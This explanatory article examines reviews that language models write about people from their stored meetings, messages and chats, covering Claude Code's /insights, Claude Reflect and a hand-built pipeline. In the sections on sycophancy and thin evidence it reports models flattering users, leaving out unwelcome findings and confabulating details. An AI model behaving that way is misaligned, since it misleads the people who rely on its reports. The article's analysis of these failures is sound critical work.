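# Using a language model to review your own past conversations: how far to trust its findings and advice

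## What a review of your own conversations is

A review of your own conversations is a report that a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes about a person after reading conversations that person took part in. The person gives the model an archive of stored conversations, which can be meeting transcripts, messages, or past chats with an AI, and asks what they do badly and how to improve. The model returns a set of findings, usually with advice.

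Dan Shipper, chief executive of the company Every, described one such request in *The AI-native startup* (2025), an episode of Lenny's Podcast. He downloads all his meeting notes into a folder and opens Claude Code, an Anthropic program that can read files on a computer and work through a task unsupervised. He then asks it to find every time he "subtly avoided conflict". The program writes a to-do list, reads the files one by one while taking notes, and answers from those notes.

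The request has since become a reusable set of instructions, Remote OpenClaw's *Meeting Insights Analyzer*, which credits Shipper with the idea and includes a made-up sample answer. In the sample, the user avoided conflict 23 times across 15 meetings. In one instance, 14 minutes into a one-to-one with a colleague, Sarah, the user suggests that "maybe we could, like, potentially" look at the timeline again. The sample explains that this was a mistake because Sarah's project was late and she could easily have missed the urgency, and it gives a blunter sentence to use instead.

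### Three kinds of archive

Shipper's archive came from recorded speech. Zoom, Google Meet and note-taking apps such as Granola and Otter turn meetings into text that a user can export. With some services, the user doesn't need to export anything. Anthropic's *Read AI* describes a connector, a link between Claude and an outside service, that gives Claude full transcripts, summaries and "engagement metrics".

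A transcript leaves out most of what accompanied the words, such as tone of voice and facial expressions. "Fine" looks the same on the page whether it was said warmly or through clenched teeth, and a model can't tell that the user softened a criticism because Sarah was close to tears. The transcript also leaves out any conversation in the corridor afterwards, where the user may have told her plainly that the project was late. Meeting notes contain even less, because a person or a program has already chosen what to keep.

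Transcripts also need speaker attribution, which means deciding who said which words in a recording. A review tool must then work out which speaker is the user. maximcoding's *Meeting Insights Analyzer*, a tool that shares its name with the one above, asks when the labels are ambiguous. Otherwise it infers the user from the file name or from whoever speaks most often. Guessing by who speaks most often will usually work for a talkative manager, but if a quiet user wants to know why they rarely get to speak, the tool could review the colleague who interrupts them instead.

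Written messages between people (email, texts, workplace chat) mostly avoid this trouble, because each one records its sender and exact wording. They lack tone of voice and facial expressions, but the recipient didn't have those either, so the model is closer to the recipient's position than it can be to that of someone in a meeting. A larger gap is that the archive leaves out what happened between messages. For example, a curt "ok, do it" reads differently if it followed an hour's friendly phone call.

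A person's chats with an AI contain the full text of both sides. People use them to learn how they treat others, but those others, such as a boss or partner, appear only as the user describes them. The chats also overrepresent whatever people bring to a chatbot. If someone asks for help with every difficult email and none of the easy ones, a review of their chats will make it look as if most of their emails are difficult.

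The chatbot may not have access to all of those chats, either. Incognito chats stay out of Claude's memory and its searches, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and by default Claude doesn't store health, religion, politics and similar subjects in memory. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* describes a private mode with much the same effect. The model often receives the remaining chats as a memory profile, a short summary of the user that the chatbot builds from them and reads before answering. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory "does not retain every detail from every conversation". A review could also rest on a conversation that the user can no longer open and check, because deleting a chat in either ChatGPT or Claude leaves behind the memory entries that came from it.

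A review is also limited by the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at one time. Developers measure this in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list a window of one million tokens, in beta, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute comes to 9,000 words, or very roughly 12,000 tokens, so a window of that size holds about eighty hours of meetings. That would cover a month, but not a year, for someone who spends four hours of every working day in meetings. Even with only a month of meetings, Claude can lose access to the full text if the user keeps asking follow-up questions, because since November 2025 it has summarised earlier messages whenever a chat nears its limit.

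### Five kinds of statement

Whatever the archive, a review mixes five kinds of statement, and they need quite different evidence.

| Kind | Example | What the words alone don't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Count | "You spoke 62% of the words." | Whether the transcript credits each word to the right speaker |
| Event | "You cut Ana off on 3 May." | Whether Ana had finished, or minded |
| Pattern | "You change the subject when challenged." | How often you were challenged and stayed on the subject |
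| Trait | "You are anxious." | Whether the behaviour has some other cause, and whether it holds elsewhere |
| Recommendation | "Pause before replying." | Whether pausing would help with anything you care about |

A count needs the least inference. Anyone who divides the user's words by the total in the same transcript, using the same counting rule, gets the same figure. But that figure can be wrong if the transcript is wrong. Suppose a transcript credits the user with 6,200 of 10,000 words, but Ana spoke 500 of those. The user's true share is 57%, not 62%. Another set of instructions listed by Remote OpenClaw flags anyone who speaks more than 60% of the time in a one-to-many meeting as "dominating", so in such a meeting this error would get the user flagged. The label also adds a judgment to the count, since someone giving a training session should speak well over 60% of the time.

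Counting rules can themselves be odd. The same instructions count a turn as an interruption if it starts within two seconds of the previous speaker's last timestamp. If that timestamp marks the end of the speaker's turn, nearly every quick reply counts as an interruption, because people in ordinary conversation tend to answer in well under a second.

A finding about an event is the easiest kind to look up because it concerns one moment. You can read the transcript for 3 May or, better, play the recording. But "cut off" is an interpretation. Ana may have trailed off and been glad that somebody finished her sentence.

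Evidence for a pattern has to include the times when the behavior didn't happen. The specimen reports that the user hedged critical feedback eight times across seven meetings, but not how often the user gave it plainly. Eight times out of nine would be a habit, while eight out of eighty would be closer to an exception. The count also depends on what qualifies as hedging. *Meeting Insights Analyzer* proposes words such as "maybe" and "I think", which people also use when they are honestly unsure.

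A trait describes what a person is like, beyond what they did, and here the archive begins to lack the evidence. People who change the subject when challenged might be anxious, but they might equally be protecting a confidence or chairing a meeting with ten minutes left, and their words could be identical in each case. Calling someone anxious also implies that they are more anxious than most people, and in more settings than the Tuesday project meeting. An archive from one job doesn't include those other people or settings.

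Advice such as "pause before replying" is a prediction that your conversations would go better if you paused, and no record of past conversations contains the result of something you haven't tried. What counts as better also depends on the person, since a negotiator and a new parent may want different things from a pause. The usefulness of advice depends on more than the accuracy of the findings behind it. Pausing could help someone the model has wrongly labelled anxious, and an accurate count of filler words could lead to advice that changes nothing.

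Each successive row of the table requires more that isn't in the text. The first requires a rule for counting, the second an interpretation of a moment, the third a comparison across moments, the fourth a theory of the person, and the fifth a prediction. A review can present all five kinds of statement in the same assured tone, sometimes within one sentence ("You get anxious when challenged, so pause before replying").

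### Words for what can go wrong

Confabulation is a fluent statement about the archive that nothing in the archive supports, such as a quotation nobody uttered or a quarrel in a meeting that never took place. It can be hard to spot because the invented detail is often plausible. The specimen's suggested wording puts Sarah's project two weeks behind schedule, but the line it quotes from the user doesn't show a delay. In a real review, the model would have confabulated the delay unless another passage in the transcripts established it. Over-reading is a separate fault, in which the model concludes too much from real evidence, such as calling someone anxious on the basis of three genuine quotations.

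Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or side with the user more than the facts warrant. In a review, the obvious danger is that the model will flatter the user, or take their side in a quarrel when the other party isn't there to object. Sycophancy could plausibly work against the user too. Someone who asks for all the times they avoided conflict has assumed there were some, and a model inclined to agree will find examples even if the conversations don't support them.

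Consistency is how far repeated runs on the same archive give the same finding. Validity is how far a finding agrees with an independent measure of the thing it describes. For speaking time, that measure could be a hand count, and for anxiety it could be a tested questionnaire or the judgement of people who know the person well. Running a review twice checks only consistency. If two speakers' names are swapped in a transcript, ten runs may all give the user's share of the words as 62%, and all ten will be wrong. Poor consistency is still a reason to doubt the findings, since two contradictory accounts of the same person in the same month can't both be correct.

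### How the practice spread

OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024. At first, it stored details that users asked ChatGPT to keep or that ChatGPT picked up during conversations. On 10 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations. Plus and Pro subscribers got this first, and free users got a lighter version, covering recent conversations, from 3 June. The update let users ask for a review by typing one question, without exporting any files.

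Other companies followed within months. On 11 August 2025, Anthropic began letting users on some paid plans have Claude search their past chats. Google's *Catch up on the newest features in August’s Gemini Drop* (2025) listed a similar ability for Gemini four days later.

Then the companies began to offer their own reviews. OpenAI announced Your Year with ChatGPT on 22 December 2025, in a post reproduced by Thurrott, a technology news site. It gave users in five countries awards based on their usage, plus a personalised poem and image. The post described the content as "high-level themes" from the year's conversations. In July 2026 Anthropic added a monthly recap, Reflect, which it announced in *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026). Reflect left beta on 24 November, according to Jalloh's *Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini All Shipped New Features Nobody Announced* (2026). People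 still write their own requests as well. In December 2026 TGRT Haber's *CHATGPT özeti için Spotify Wrapped promptu girerek 2026 yılına göz atın* (2026), a Turkish news item, presented a prompt that has ChatGPT analyse a user's chats from the year and pick out their interests, personal goals and turning points.

Recorded speech reached language models separately, through exported files and connectors. Chris Pedregal of Granola told Platformer, a technology newsletter, that of everything the company charts, use of the app's connection for AI agents was growing fastest. Pedregal thinks people are often right not to revisit old meetings, but says that agents "have a lot more cycles" and do revisit them. On 12 November 2026 Anthropic started a beta of Claude Meetings, in which Claude joins a Google Meet call as a visible participant and takes notes. Business customers whose plans include it can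 now use one product both to take notes on a meeting and to comment on how the participants behaved.

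## How the report is made

Outsiders have documented, almost step by step, the pipeline behind /insights, a command in Claude Code. The command produces a web page about how the user has been working with the program, including what they use it for, what they do well and what gets in their way. It reviews coding sessions, so most findings concern how the user gives instructions to a machine. But little in the design depends on code, and a developer could use much the same pipeline to review records of meetings.

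The developer Rob Zolkos described the command in February 2026. It works in five stages.

1. Ordinary code goes through the stored sessions and discards some of them.
2. If a transcript runs to more than 30,000 characters, the program cuts it into chunks of 25,000, and a model summarises each chunk.
3. A model reads each session, or its summaries, and fills in a fixed set of categories, such as what the user wanted, whether they got it, how satisfied they seemed and what went wrong.
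4. Ordinary code adds up the categories across sessions.
5. A model writes the report from those totals and from short summaries of the sessions.

The model in the last stage is never given the full transcripts. If a pipeline like this one produced the finding that you interrupt people, the model would have written it without reading any of the interruptions, using only a total and a few lines about each session from an earlier stage.

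### What drops out before the writing starts

The session count at the top of a report can be far larger than the number of sessions a model has read. *Claude Code Insights*, a report from early February 2026 that one user put online, covers 22,545 sessions in 41 days, or about 550 a day, so scripts presumably started most of them. Starlog's *Breaking the 200-Session Ceiling*, an article about a tool that rebuilds /insights with higher limits, reports that the original analyses at most 200 sessions and sends records from only 50 of them to the model that writes the report. On those figures, that model had notes on about one session in 450. If the program keeps the most recent sessions, the 200 it analysed would cover roughly nine hours of the six weeks.

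A second user's report, also called *Claude Code Insights* and dated March 2026, gives both numbers in its heading, "74 sessions (476 total)", but doesn't explain why the other 402 are not counted in the 74. Accounts of the limits also differ. Claude Code for Marketers' *The command that shows you how you actually use Claude Code* gives them as the past 30 days and up to 50 sessions. That might be a muddled version of Starlog's 50 records, or it might describe a different release. Anthropic does change the command. According to claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.149*, a release of 22 May 2026 included a fix to /insights.

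According to Starlog, the command also shortens the messages within each session, cutting every user message to 500 characters (about 85 words) and every reply to 300 (about 50 words). Assuming it keeps the beginning, a long message that opens with thanks and ends with a complaint would lose the complaint. Someone who writes careful, 400-word instructions would seem to break off mid-thought, and the report might wrongly advise them to give more detail.

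The summaries shorten what remains. A chunk of 25,000 characters is around 6,000 tokens, and Starlog gives the limit for a summary as 500 tokens, so at most about a twelfth of the length survives. In a meeting, a chunk would hold around half an hour of talk. A good summary of it keeps the decisions and drops the hedges, false starts and interruptions, which are what someone asking about their conversational habits wants to know about. Even an accurate summary loses these details, and some summaries also contain errors.

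The cuts between chunks can also separate a cause from its effect. If a quarrel starts near the end of one chunk and the user apologises at the start of the next, one summary will describe an unresolved quarrel and the other an unexplained apology.

### How labels turn into numbers

In the third stage, a model sorts each session into predefined categories. For example, it records a user who carries on without complaining as likely satisfied, though the user may have given up on getting a proper answer and fixed the problem by hand. This rule makes some sense for a company that wants to know how its product is doing, since people seldom praise a program and most sessions would otherwise have no score. It would work badly in a review of meetings, because a manager who talks over people until they stop objecting would score well.

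Adding up the model's labels with code makes them look much more reliable than they do one at a time, but it doesn't make them more accurate. rentierdigital's *I Let Claude Code Audit My Own 374 Sessions* describes a report that found 73 cases of "wrong approach", and calls these "Not estimates. Sessions analyzed, categorized, counted." The addition is presumably right, but each of the 73 is a model's opinion that Claude had taken a wrong approach.

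A made-up example shows how far off such a total could be. Suppose 40 of the 374 sessions really involved a wrong approach, and the model labels nine in ten sessions correctly, whether or not they involved one. It would catch 36 of the 40, but it would also wrongly label about 33 of the other 334. The report's total would be 69, nearly half of them false, and the user couldn't tell from the total which ones were false.

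The report with the 73 cases also gives an average of 143 messages a day, but 3,163 messages over 28 days is 113 a day. An average of 143 would fit about 22 days, so the program probably left out the days on which the user sent nothing. Both averages are correct, but only the lower one covers all 28 days.

The rebuilt tool that Starlog describes also saves each session's labels and reuses them in later reports, so the user pays only for new sessions. If the model misread a session from March, the error goes into every later report that covers March. Running the tool twice is therefore a poor test even of consistency, because the second run doesn't read the old sessions again.

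### Why there are always three problems

The prompts for the final stage require three strengths and three problems, whether or not the sessions contain that many. A user with one serious problem will also get two weak ones added to fill the list, while a user with nine will get only three and could reasonably think the list was complete. The number of problems in the report therefore doesn't show how many the user has. It also doesn't fall as the user improves, so someone who fixes all three in March will get three more in April and may well conclude that they haven't improved.

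Demanding three problems gets at least one real criticism, if there is one, from a model that is inclined to flatter and might otherwise report none. But the third criticism comes in the same format and tone as the first, so the reader can't easily tell whether it was included only to fill the quota. A prompt could instead ask for up to three problems, with the number of sessions in which each occurred, and allow "none" as an answer. That would keep some of the pressure to criticize while helping the reader see which criticisms have little support.

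The same objection applies to the strengths. The March report praises its user for writing handoff documents, which keep a long project going from one session to the next, and calls this "a skill most users never develop". The documents may be excellent, but the model made up the comparison, because it was working from one person's sessions, which contain no information about what most users do. Claude Code for Marketers received a similar compliment, "a prolific, high-velocity builder", and treated it as a finding from the session history, though it would fit almost anyone who uses Claude Code enough to be curious about their statistics.

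Separate sections can also make one incident look like several. The rebuilt tool writes its eight sections in eight simultaneous calls to the model, all using the same records. If an incident appears under "Where Things Go Wrong" and again as the reason for a suggestion, the reader may take the second mention as confirmation of the first.

The advice is also limited because the model chooses which features to recommend from a list of Claude Code's own features. If a user's real problem is that they start work before deciding what they want, the report can include that elsewhere, but every feature it can recommend involves using more of the product.

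Other suggestions are lines to add to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads when it starts. The software consultancy SSW recommends acting on the reports, but warns that the suggestions come from repetition, "not judgement", and can "codify a bad habit as easily as a good one". If a user keeps telling Claude to skip the tests because they are in a hurry, a suggestion based on repetition would be to skip the tests every time.

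### Claude Reflect

Anthropic's other review, Reflect, covers chats in the ordinary Claude app. The company describes its inputs and outputs, but not the steps between them. According to Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*, the user gets a short opening summary, three statistics (most active day, peak hour and total conversations), a percentage breakdown of topics, and observations about their skills. They can choose a period from the current month up to the past year.

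Reflect draws on the same chat history as Claude's memory, so it excludes incognito chats and works only when memory is on. It also skips any conversation that used a health integration such as Apple Health. At launch it left out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks. If a programmer used Claude Code for work and the ordinary app only for dinner ideas, their recap would have covered only the cooking.

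The recap also excludes emails and files from connected services, but it can use what Claude wrote about them. This protects the emails but can make the recap less accurate. If Claude summarised a colleague's message as "Sarah is annoyed about the deadline", the recap can use that sentence but not Sarah's message. If Claude misread the message, the recap could repeat the mistake because it lacks the original text to check against.

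Anthropic warns that "occasional inaccuracies can occur in the proportions or the narrative summary", because Claude generates both. The warning about proportions is more useful, since readers already expect a narrative to involve interpretation. A figure like "Career planning, 31%" also depends on a judgment about which chats were about career planning, even though it looks like a simple count. The warning doesn't cover the three headline statistics, which ordinary code could calculate correctly every time from timestamps and a total.

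Anthropic also restricts how Reflect treats distressing or sensitive topics. The recap never opens with them or gives them a count or percentage, and links to support may appear beside it. These rules are humane, but they prevent the recap from giving a full picture of what someone talked about. If a third of a person's chats concerned their divorce, and Claude treated the subject as sensitive, the percentages would have to leave out the divorce or include it in a vaguer category. Anthropic said when it announced the feature that sensitive conversations can still appear "at a high level". Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged even these summaries can reveal sensitive patterns.

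The report groups its observations about skills under four headings. Delegation is deciding what to hand to an AI and what to do yourself. Description is explaining to the AI what you want, discernment is judging what comes back, and diligence is taking responsibility for how you use it, including what you tell others about its part in your work. All four concern the user's dealings with AI, so if someone has spent months asking Claude how to handle their mother, the observations will be about things like how well they explained the situation to Claude.

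Chats are also better evidence for some headings than for others. Description happens in the chat, where the model can read every instruction. Diligence mostly happens elsewhere. For example, the chat may never mention whether you told your boss that Claude drafted the proposal. Discernment is partly visible. One of Anthropic's sample observations is that the user often reworks email drafts in their own voice, but Claude can see this only if the user brings the reworked draft back. Otherwise, the chat looks the same as if the user had sent every draft unread.

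Each observation comes with a next step, such as creating a project so that the user doesn't have to explain the background again. As in /insights, these steps tend to involve the product's own features, though less exclusively. According to Anthropic, Reflect also includes occasional prompts about which tasks users would rather keep doing themselves, even if Claude would be quicker, and links to settings for quiet hours and breaks.

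It isn't certain that Reflect has left beta. Jalloh reports that it did on 24 November 2026. Anthropic's release notes up to 12 November list it only as a beta, but they end too early to confirm or contradict the report.

### A pipeline that gives the model less to do

Vadim Drobinin built the review described in *Am I a Bad Friend?* from scratch. It drew on about twenty years of Drobinin's own messages, 1.2 million in all, from Telegram, VK (a Russian social network), Instagram, Facebook and Twitter. Drobinin collected them partly out of a sense of being bad at keeping up relationships. The aim was a private collection of linked notes, with entries for people, places, events and each day's conversations.

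First, Drobinin's code removed the noise. The longest thread, with a partner, had more than 486,000 messages, and about 41% of them were links, pictures, emoji and filler. Because dropping every message shorter than three words would also have removed "he died", Drobinin instead counted the most common short expressions, went through the top 80 by hand, and kept a protected list of short messages that record life events. /insights also discards material, but here a person who knew what the messages meant did some of the discarding.

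A model then read the remaining messages in chunks and proposed dated entries in a fixed format, along with a list of things it couldn't resolve, such as which of several Johns a message referred to. An ordinary script, not the model, added the entries to the notes and attached a source pointer to each, giving the chat and the range of messages behind it. The script also kept a database of where everything came from, so Drobinin could remove all the entries from one bad run without touching the rest.

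The pointers made it possible to trace mistakes. In one chat, Drobinin had helped a friend work out the cost of Apple's iPhone Upgrade Program, and the model recorded that Drobinin had bought a phone. Every detail except the buyer had some basis in the conversation, so the entry would have looked plausible in a list of purchases. Drobinin then added a rule that the model may not record a life event unless the source contains explicit first-person wording such as "I bought" or "I signed". Mistakes like this are the main reason the instructions grew from 8 kilobytes to about 80.

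Checking an entry can take a lot of reading even with pointers. The example that Drobinin prints covers message numbers 730372 to 730650, which could be as many as 279 messages. Telegram also numbers messages differently in exports made on different dates, so the pointers are only useful to someone who keeps the original files. Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports* describes a similar feature in a commercial product, which reviews how whole teams use Claude and lets the reader open the sessions behind each group of tasks.

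### What the error rate covers

Drobinin reports a false-positive rate of under 1% on 200 events held back for testing, when the model read fewer than 6,000 messages at a time. That means at most one false positive, which is a good result for messy, multilingual chat, although 200 events is a small test.

It is less clear what the rate is a percentage of. Before choosing a method, Drobinin calculated that a false-positive rate of 1% of messages would mean 12,000 fake events across 1.2 million messages. A test on 200 events more naturally gives the percentage of recorded events that are false. If the collection held 5,000 events, 1% of those would be 50. Both measures are sensible, but confusing them in this example would make the estimate of fake events wrong by a factor of 240.

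Neither version covers the events that the model missed. A program that recorded one event correctly and missed all the others would have a false-positive rate of zero. The rule that followed the phone error probably increased the number of missed events. "Got the keys!!" and a friend's "congratulations on the new job" both lack the word "I". Russian speakers also often leave out the pronoun, so a strict reading of the rule could remove more from the Russian chats than from the English ones. The rule may still have been worth having, since a false entry in your own life story is more annoying than a gap. But the published figure reflects only the false entries that the rule prevents, not any real events it removes.

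The figure also covers events, while Drobinin's most personal finding came from labels for mood. Drobinin first let the model describe the mood of each day's conversation in its own words. After about 9,000 days of conversation, it had produced more than 5,700 different descriptions, including "garden-prep", which were too varied to total. Drobinin started again with 18 fixed tags, each marked as applying to Drobinin, to the other person or to both. /insights also needs a fixed list of categories to produce totals. Such lists can differ in who writes them and how well they fit the conversations.

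Drobinin had thought of himself as "the supportive friend", but the new tags marked 50 days as mentoring and 59 as support, and he concluded that his reflex is "to explain, not to listen". Those two groups make up about 2% of the 5,695 days in his chart. If the model mislabelled 1% of all the days, 57 would be wrong, which is more than the whole mentoring group. The errors wouldn't all fall in that group, and his conclusion may be right, but the test on 200 events can't support it because it didn't test those tags.

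Here the model assigned the labels, code made charts from them, and Drobinin, the person under review, drew the conclusion from the charts. People can read too much into a chart about themselves as easily as a model can. But because the steps were separate, Drobinin could doubt the conclusion without doubting the count, or open the records for the 50 days labeled "mentoring" to check whether the label was fair.

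Drobinin also used a script to look for mechanical faults such as duplicate citations. The script couldn't detect confabulation, so after each batch Drobinin compared five to ten random entries with their sources. Drobinin gave no weight to the model's own statements of confidence. All this took more than 200 runs and between 15 and 20 billion tokens, which Drobinin prices at around $15,000 on Claude Opus, an amount few people will spend on a review like this.

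### Pasting transcripts into a chat

Most people will use a much simpler method than /insights. They will paste or attach some transcripts in a chat window and ask for a review. The large advantage of this method is that the model writing the review has access to the actual words, as long as the text fits in the context window. It can quote the sentence in which you softened your criticism of Sarah's project, and it can notice something that no list of categories covers, such as a habit of joking just before bad news.

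| | /insights | Reflect | Drobinin's pipeline | Pasting into a chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the material | Code, up to a limit | Code, following Anthropic's exclusions | Drobinin, with code to remove filler | The user |
| What the findings rest on | Totals and short summaries | Chat history; stages in between undescribed | Charts of labelled entries | The full text, while it fits |
| Who sets the categories | The command's designers | Anthropic, under four skill headings | Drobinin, after a failed attempt without any | Whoever writes the prompt |
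| How to trace a finding | Some reports cite particular moments | No method described | A source pointer on every entry | Quotations, if the user asks for them |

This access comes with drawbacks. A dedicated pipeline goes through the sessions one at a time and fills in the same form for each, so a dull meeting gets the same treatment as a dramatic one. In a chat, nothing forces the model to give twenty transcripts equal attention, and the user may not be able to tell from the answer that it relied mainly on three of them. Totals are also less dependable. If the model gives the number of interruptions without running code to count them, it produces the figure the same way it produces the prose, so the figure is closer to an impression than a count.

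The user then has to choose which conversations to include, and their reasons for choosing can skew the findings. Someone who has just had a miserable week will tend to paste in the meetings that made it miserable. The model's finding that their meetings go badly will be correct for those meetings but may not hold for the rest.

The user also writes the prompt, and can easily reintroduce the kind of quota built into /insights. A user who asks "What are my five worst habits?" will get five from a cooperative model. This quota is harder to notice because it comes from the user rather than a hidden instruction. A loaded question, such as Shipper's about avoiding conflict, can have the same effect without specifying a number.

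The simple method loses its main advantage when the archive is too large for the model's context window. If Drobinin's messages averaged only ten tokens each, the archive would come to 12 million tokens, twelve times what a one-million-token window can hold. Anyone with an archive that large has to split it up, take notes on the parts and combine the notes, as Claude Code did with Shipper's meetings. The method is then a pipeline with the same losses between stages, except that the model decides what to write down as it goes and may do it differently for each file.

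## Four views of what such a review is worth

People can form opposite opinions of a language model's account of them. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), a paper on autobiographies written by AI, describes an online discussion in which one user said that ChatGPT "knows me better than my boss". Another user thought its description, "empathetic, thoughtful, occasionally self-critical", fitted "basically everyone on Reddit".

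Most opinions of these reviews fit one of four views. The first-hand accounts behind them come mainly from blogs and forums, so they are a skewed sample. *Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of Chinese users who ask the chatbot DeepSeek to tell their fortunes, argues that people are more eager to post an astonishingly accurate prediction than a dull or mistaken one. Very annoyed users presumably post too, while people who found their review mildly interesting mostly don't. The accounts are therefore more useful for learning why people trust or distrust a review than for estimating how often reviews are right.

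### Patterns that no single conversation shows

The most favourable view starts from the weakness of memory. You remember the meeting where you lost your temper, but probably not the forty where you talked over the same colleague a little, and each time you had a reason. Your friends have each seen only part of your life, and most are too polite to keep count. A model can go through all the conversations you give it. The University of Melbourne's *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* bases the argument on Aristotle, for whom character shows in what a person repeatedly chooses and avoids. The article says AI systems can now observe those patterns more consistently than any human could.

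rentierdigital, whose /insights report counted 73 cases of "wrong approach", adds that none of those sessions had felt wrong at the time. The same report listed 37 misunderstood requests. In one case, the writer was working on a web page that people could reach only by scanning a code on a product's packaging, and Claude added a "Buy on Amazon" button. Taken alone, that looks like a silly slip by Claude, since everyone who saw the button would already own the product. But across the other misunderstandings, the writer noticed a habit of starting sessions without telling Claude which project they concerned. The writer now opens each one with a three-sentence description, and believes this has removed most of the problem.

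A more modest version of this view holds that a review can be useful even if it finds nothing new. In Atomic Object's *What I Got Out of Claude Code Insights (Without Rebuilding My Workflow)*, a developer describes sessions that went in circles, with Claude guessing how some code worked, breaking something, and guessing again. The developer had blamed these on bad days. "None of this was news exactly", the developer writes, but seeing the same problem across dozens of sessions persuaded them to add a few lines to Claude's standing instructions.

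The ambitious view accepts the model's portrait of the whole person. In *AI As Your Psychologist*, S. Anand asked three OpenAI models, using ChatGPT's memory of his past chats, to imagine the members of a group chat discussing his personality flaws as they debated whether to let him in. From the results he listed 12 flaws, including dominating discussions and preaching humility while seeking the limelight. He called every one "spot on", except perhaps long-windedness. He hadn't realised that he had two of them, ignoring vague messages and fact-checking trivial points.

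For *The Surprising Power of LLMs*, Anand also had ChatGPT review 78 transcripts of a daily call he leads, about 298,000 words in all. It reported, among other things, that only 1% of the statements about actions included a date. Someone could attend all 78 calls without knowing that figure, which is the strongest argument for letting a model read the whole archive.

### A model trained to please

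Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers they enjoy. On the second view, this makes a model a poor critic. If you show it a draft, it will suggest a stronger opening but hardly ever advise you to give up on the piece. If you show it a year of your meetings, it is unlikely to conclude that your colleagues avoid you and have good reason to.

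The criticism a model does offer can be comfortable to hear. *What Are My Blind Spots?* describes asking ChatGPT for five blind spots and being pleased to get something other than "the usual flattery". The five were polishing things too much before testing them, taking on too much alone, caring too much about clarity, thinking faster than other people, and understating one's own influence. All of these are weaknesses a person could safely admit in a job interview. The writer even used thinking faster than others as an excuse for taking on too much alone, saying that collaborators are hard to find and may be too slow.

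Anand's 12 flaws look harsher, but all three imaginary groups decide to let him in. A member of one group concludes that his flaws are "manageable behaviors, not character issues". Anand then asked for evidence for and against each point. One model, o4-mini-high, found evidence on both sides of every criticism and rated none of them more than 75% valid. It found no evidence against two compliments, rating the claim that Anand is self-aware 90% valid and the claim that he sharpens a group and brings humour to it 95% valid. Its evidence of self-awareness included his profile, which lists humility as a goal, and his request for criticism.

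Researchers who study sycophancy have begun to define it in a way that covers such cases. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, argue that existing tests concentrate on whether a model agrees with something false, and so can miss praise, framing and omission. They propose three conditions, all of which an answer must meet to count as sycophantic:

1. The user has expressed or implied a belief, a preference or a picture of themselves.
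2. The answer moves towards it.
3. That movement makes the answer less truthful, less complete or less willing to correct the user.

A review that leaves out your worst habit to spare your feelings fails the third condition, even if every sentence in it is true. The omission is also hard for you to catch, because the review contains nothing false. A review can be kindly worded and still meet the condition, as long as it includes the habit.

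Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *LLMs as Oracles*, which compares models with older sources of guidance. Unlike an oracle's answer, a model's answer can depend on what the person asking hopes to hear, so it may strengthen whatever opinion that person already held. If you start a review believing that your team is lazy and you are too patient, the model's answer may well be that you are too patient.

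Some users have reached the same conclusion without relying on theory. In *Show HN*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News about a tool for analysing Claude Code sessions, one commenter calls /insights "straight ego fluffing". Another replies that the first got a couple of neat ideas from it and is complaining anyway.

### Thin evidence, confident portrait

The commenter who complained about ego fluffing also thought that most of the advice in /insights was the same for everyone. Some of the reports certainly describe their users in similar terms. The report that called Claude Code for Marketers "a prolific, high-velocity builder" also called Claude Code the writer's "true development partner". *Claude Code Insights*, the report of someone who built an app for following the NFL draft, describes a "prolific, product-minded builder" with "a near-constant development partner". The March 2026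 report of the same name calls the user a "prolific, ambitious builder" and Claude Code "a full-stack development partner".

All three people may well be prolific. But someone who sees only their own report can't tell how much of its wording is standard, and may mistake a general description for a discovery about themselves. Psychologists call this tendency the Barnum effect. On the third view, a review comes to feel accurate because the model writes a confident description from little evidence and the reader recalls memories that fit it.

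Simon Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, shows that ChatGPT can produce a portrait of a user from very little evidence. Its memory held a few notes about him, such as that he programs in Python, has a Mac and runs some open-source projects. When he asked what he might not know about himself, it praised his "consistent focus on blending efficiency with creativity". He writes that the illusion disappeared once he compared the answer with the notes. ChatGPT has since begun to draw on past chats, so it now has more evidence to use.

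Even a fuller archive may not contain people's reasons for what they did. rentierdigital thinks the 83% satisfaction figure in their report is too low. When they notice a mistake fifteen messages into a session, they often close it and start again, and the report counts this sensible decision as friction. The developers of the tool discussed on Hacker News had the same difficulty with their own sessions, 26% of which they reported as "abandoned", most within a minute. Commenters suggested innocent explanations, such as that the user already had what they wanted, or had forgotten to set something up and needed to restart.

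Even a plain number can lead to an unsupported conclusion. The report on the builder of the NFL app cites 403 hours in 30 days as evidence of "someone shipping real products under real deadlines". That averages more than 13 hours a day, so the total may include time when a session was open but nobody was working. SSW's worry about codifying bad habits also applies to these misreadings, because a guess about the user's intentions can become a permanent instruction.

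Anand's follow-up may be the best argument for this view. After asking for evidence, he had ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok rate how well it supported each of the 12 flaws, and he decided that five didn't have enough support. One of these was ignoring vague messages, which he had first welcomed as a discovery. ChatGPT's memory already contained a note that he ignores technical questions without enough context, and when ChatGPT explained its rating, it attributed the note to something he had said. If so, Anand had told ChatGPT about the habit, forgotten, and been surprised to hear it back. Long-windedness, the one flaw he had doubted, was among the better supported.

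The ratings are also models' opinions, and those for ignoring vague messages ranged from 4 to 8 out of 10. Even so, they give Anand little reason to trust his sense of which flaws were "spot on". He deserves credit for publishing the second post, since most people who like a description of themselves don't go on to check it.

### Count one thing and let the speaker decide

People who hold the fourth view agree that open-ended portraits are unreliable. They would have the model only count one behaviour, defined in advance, and show the speaker the result. Research on automated feedback to teachers takes this approach. For example, a program counts how often a teacher builds on what a student has said in a recorded lesson. The teacher sees the figure and decides what to do about it.

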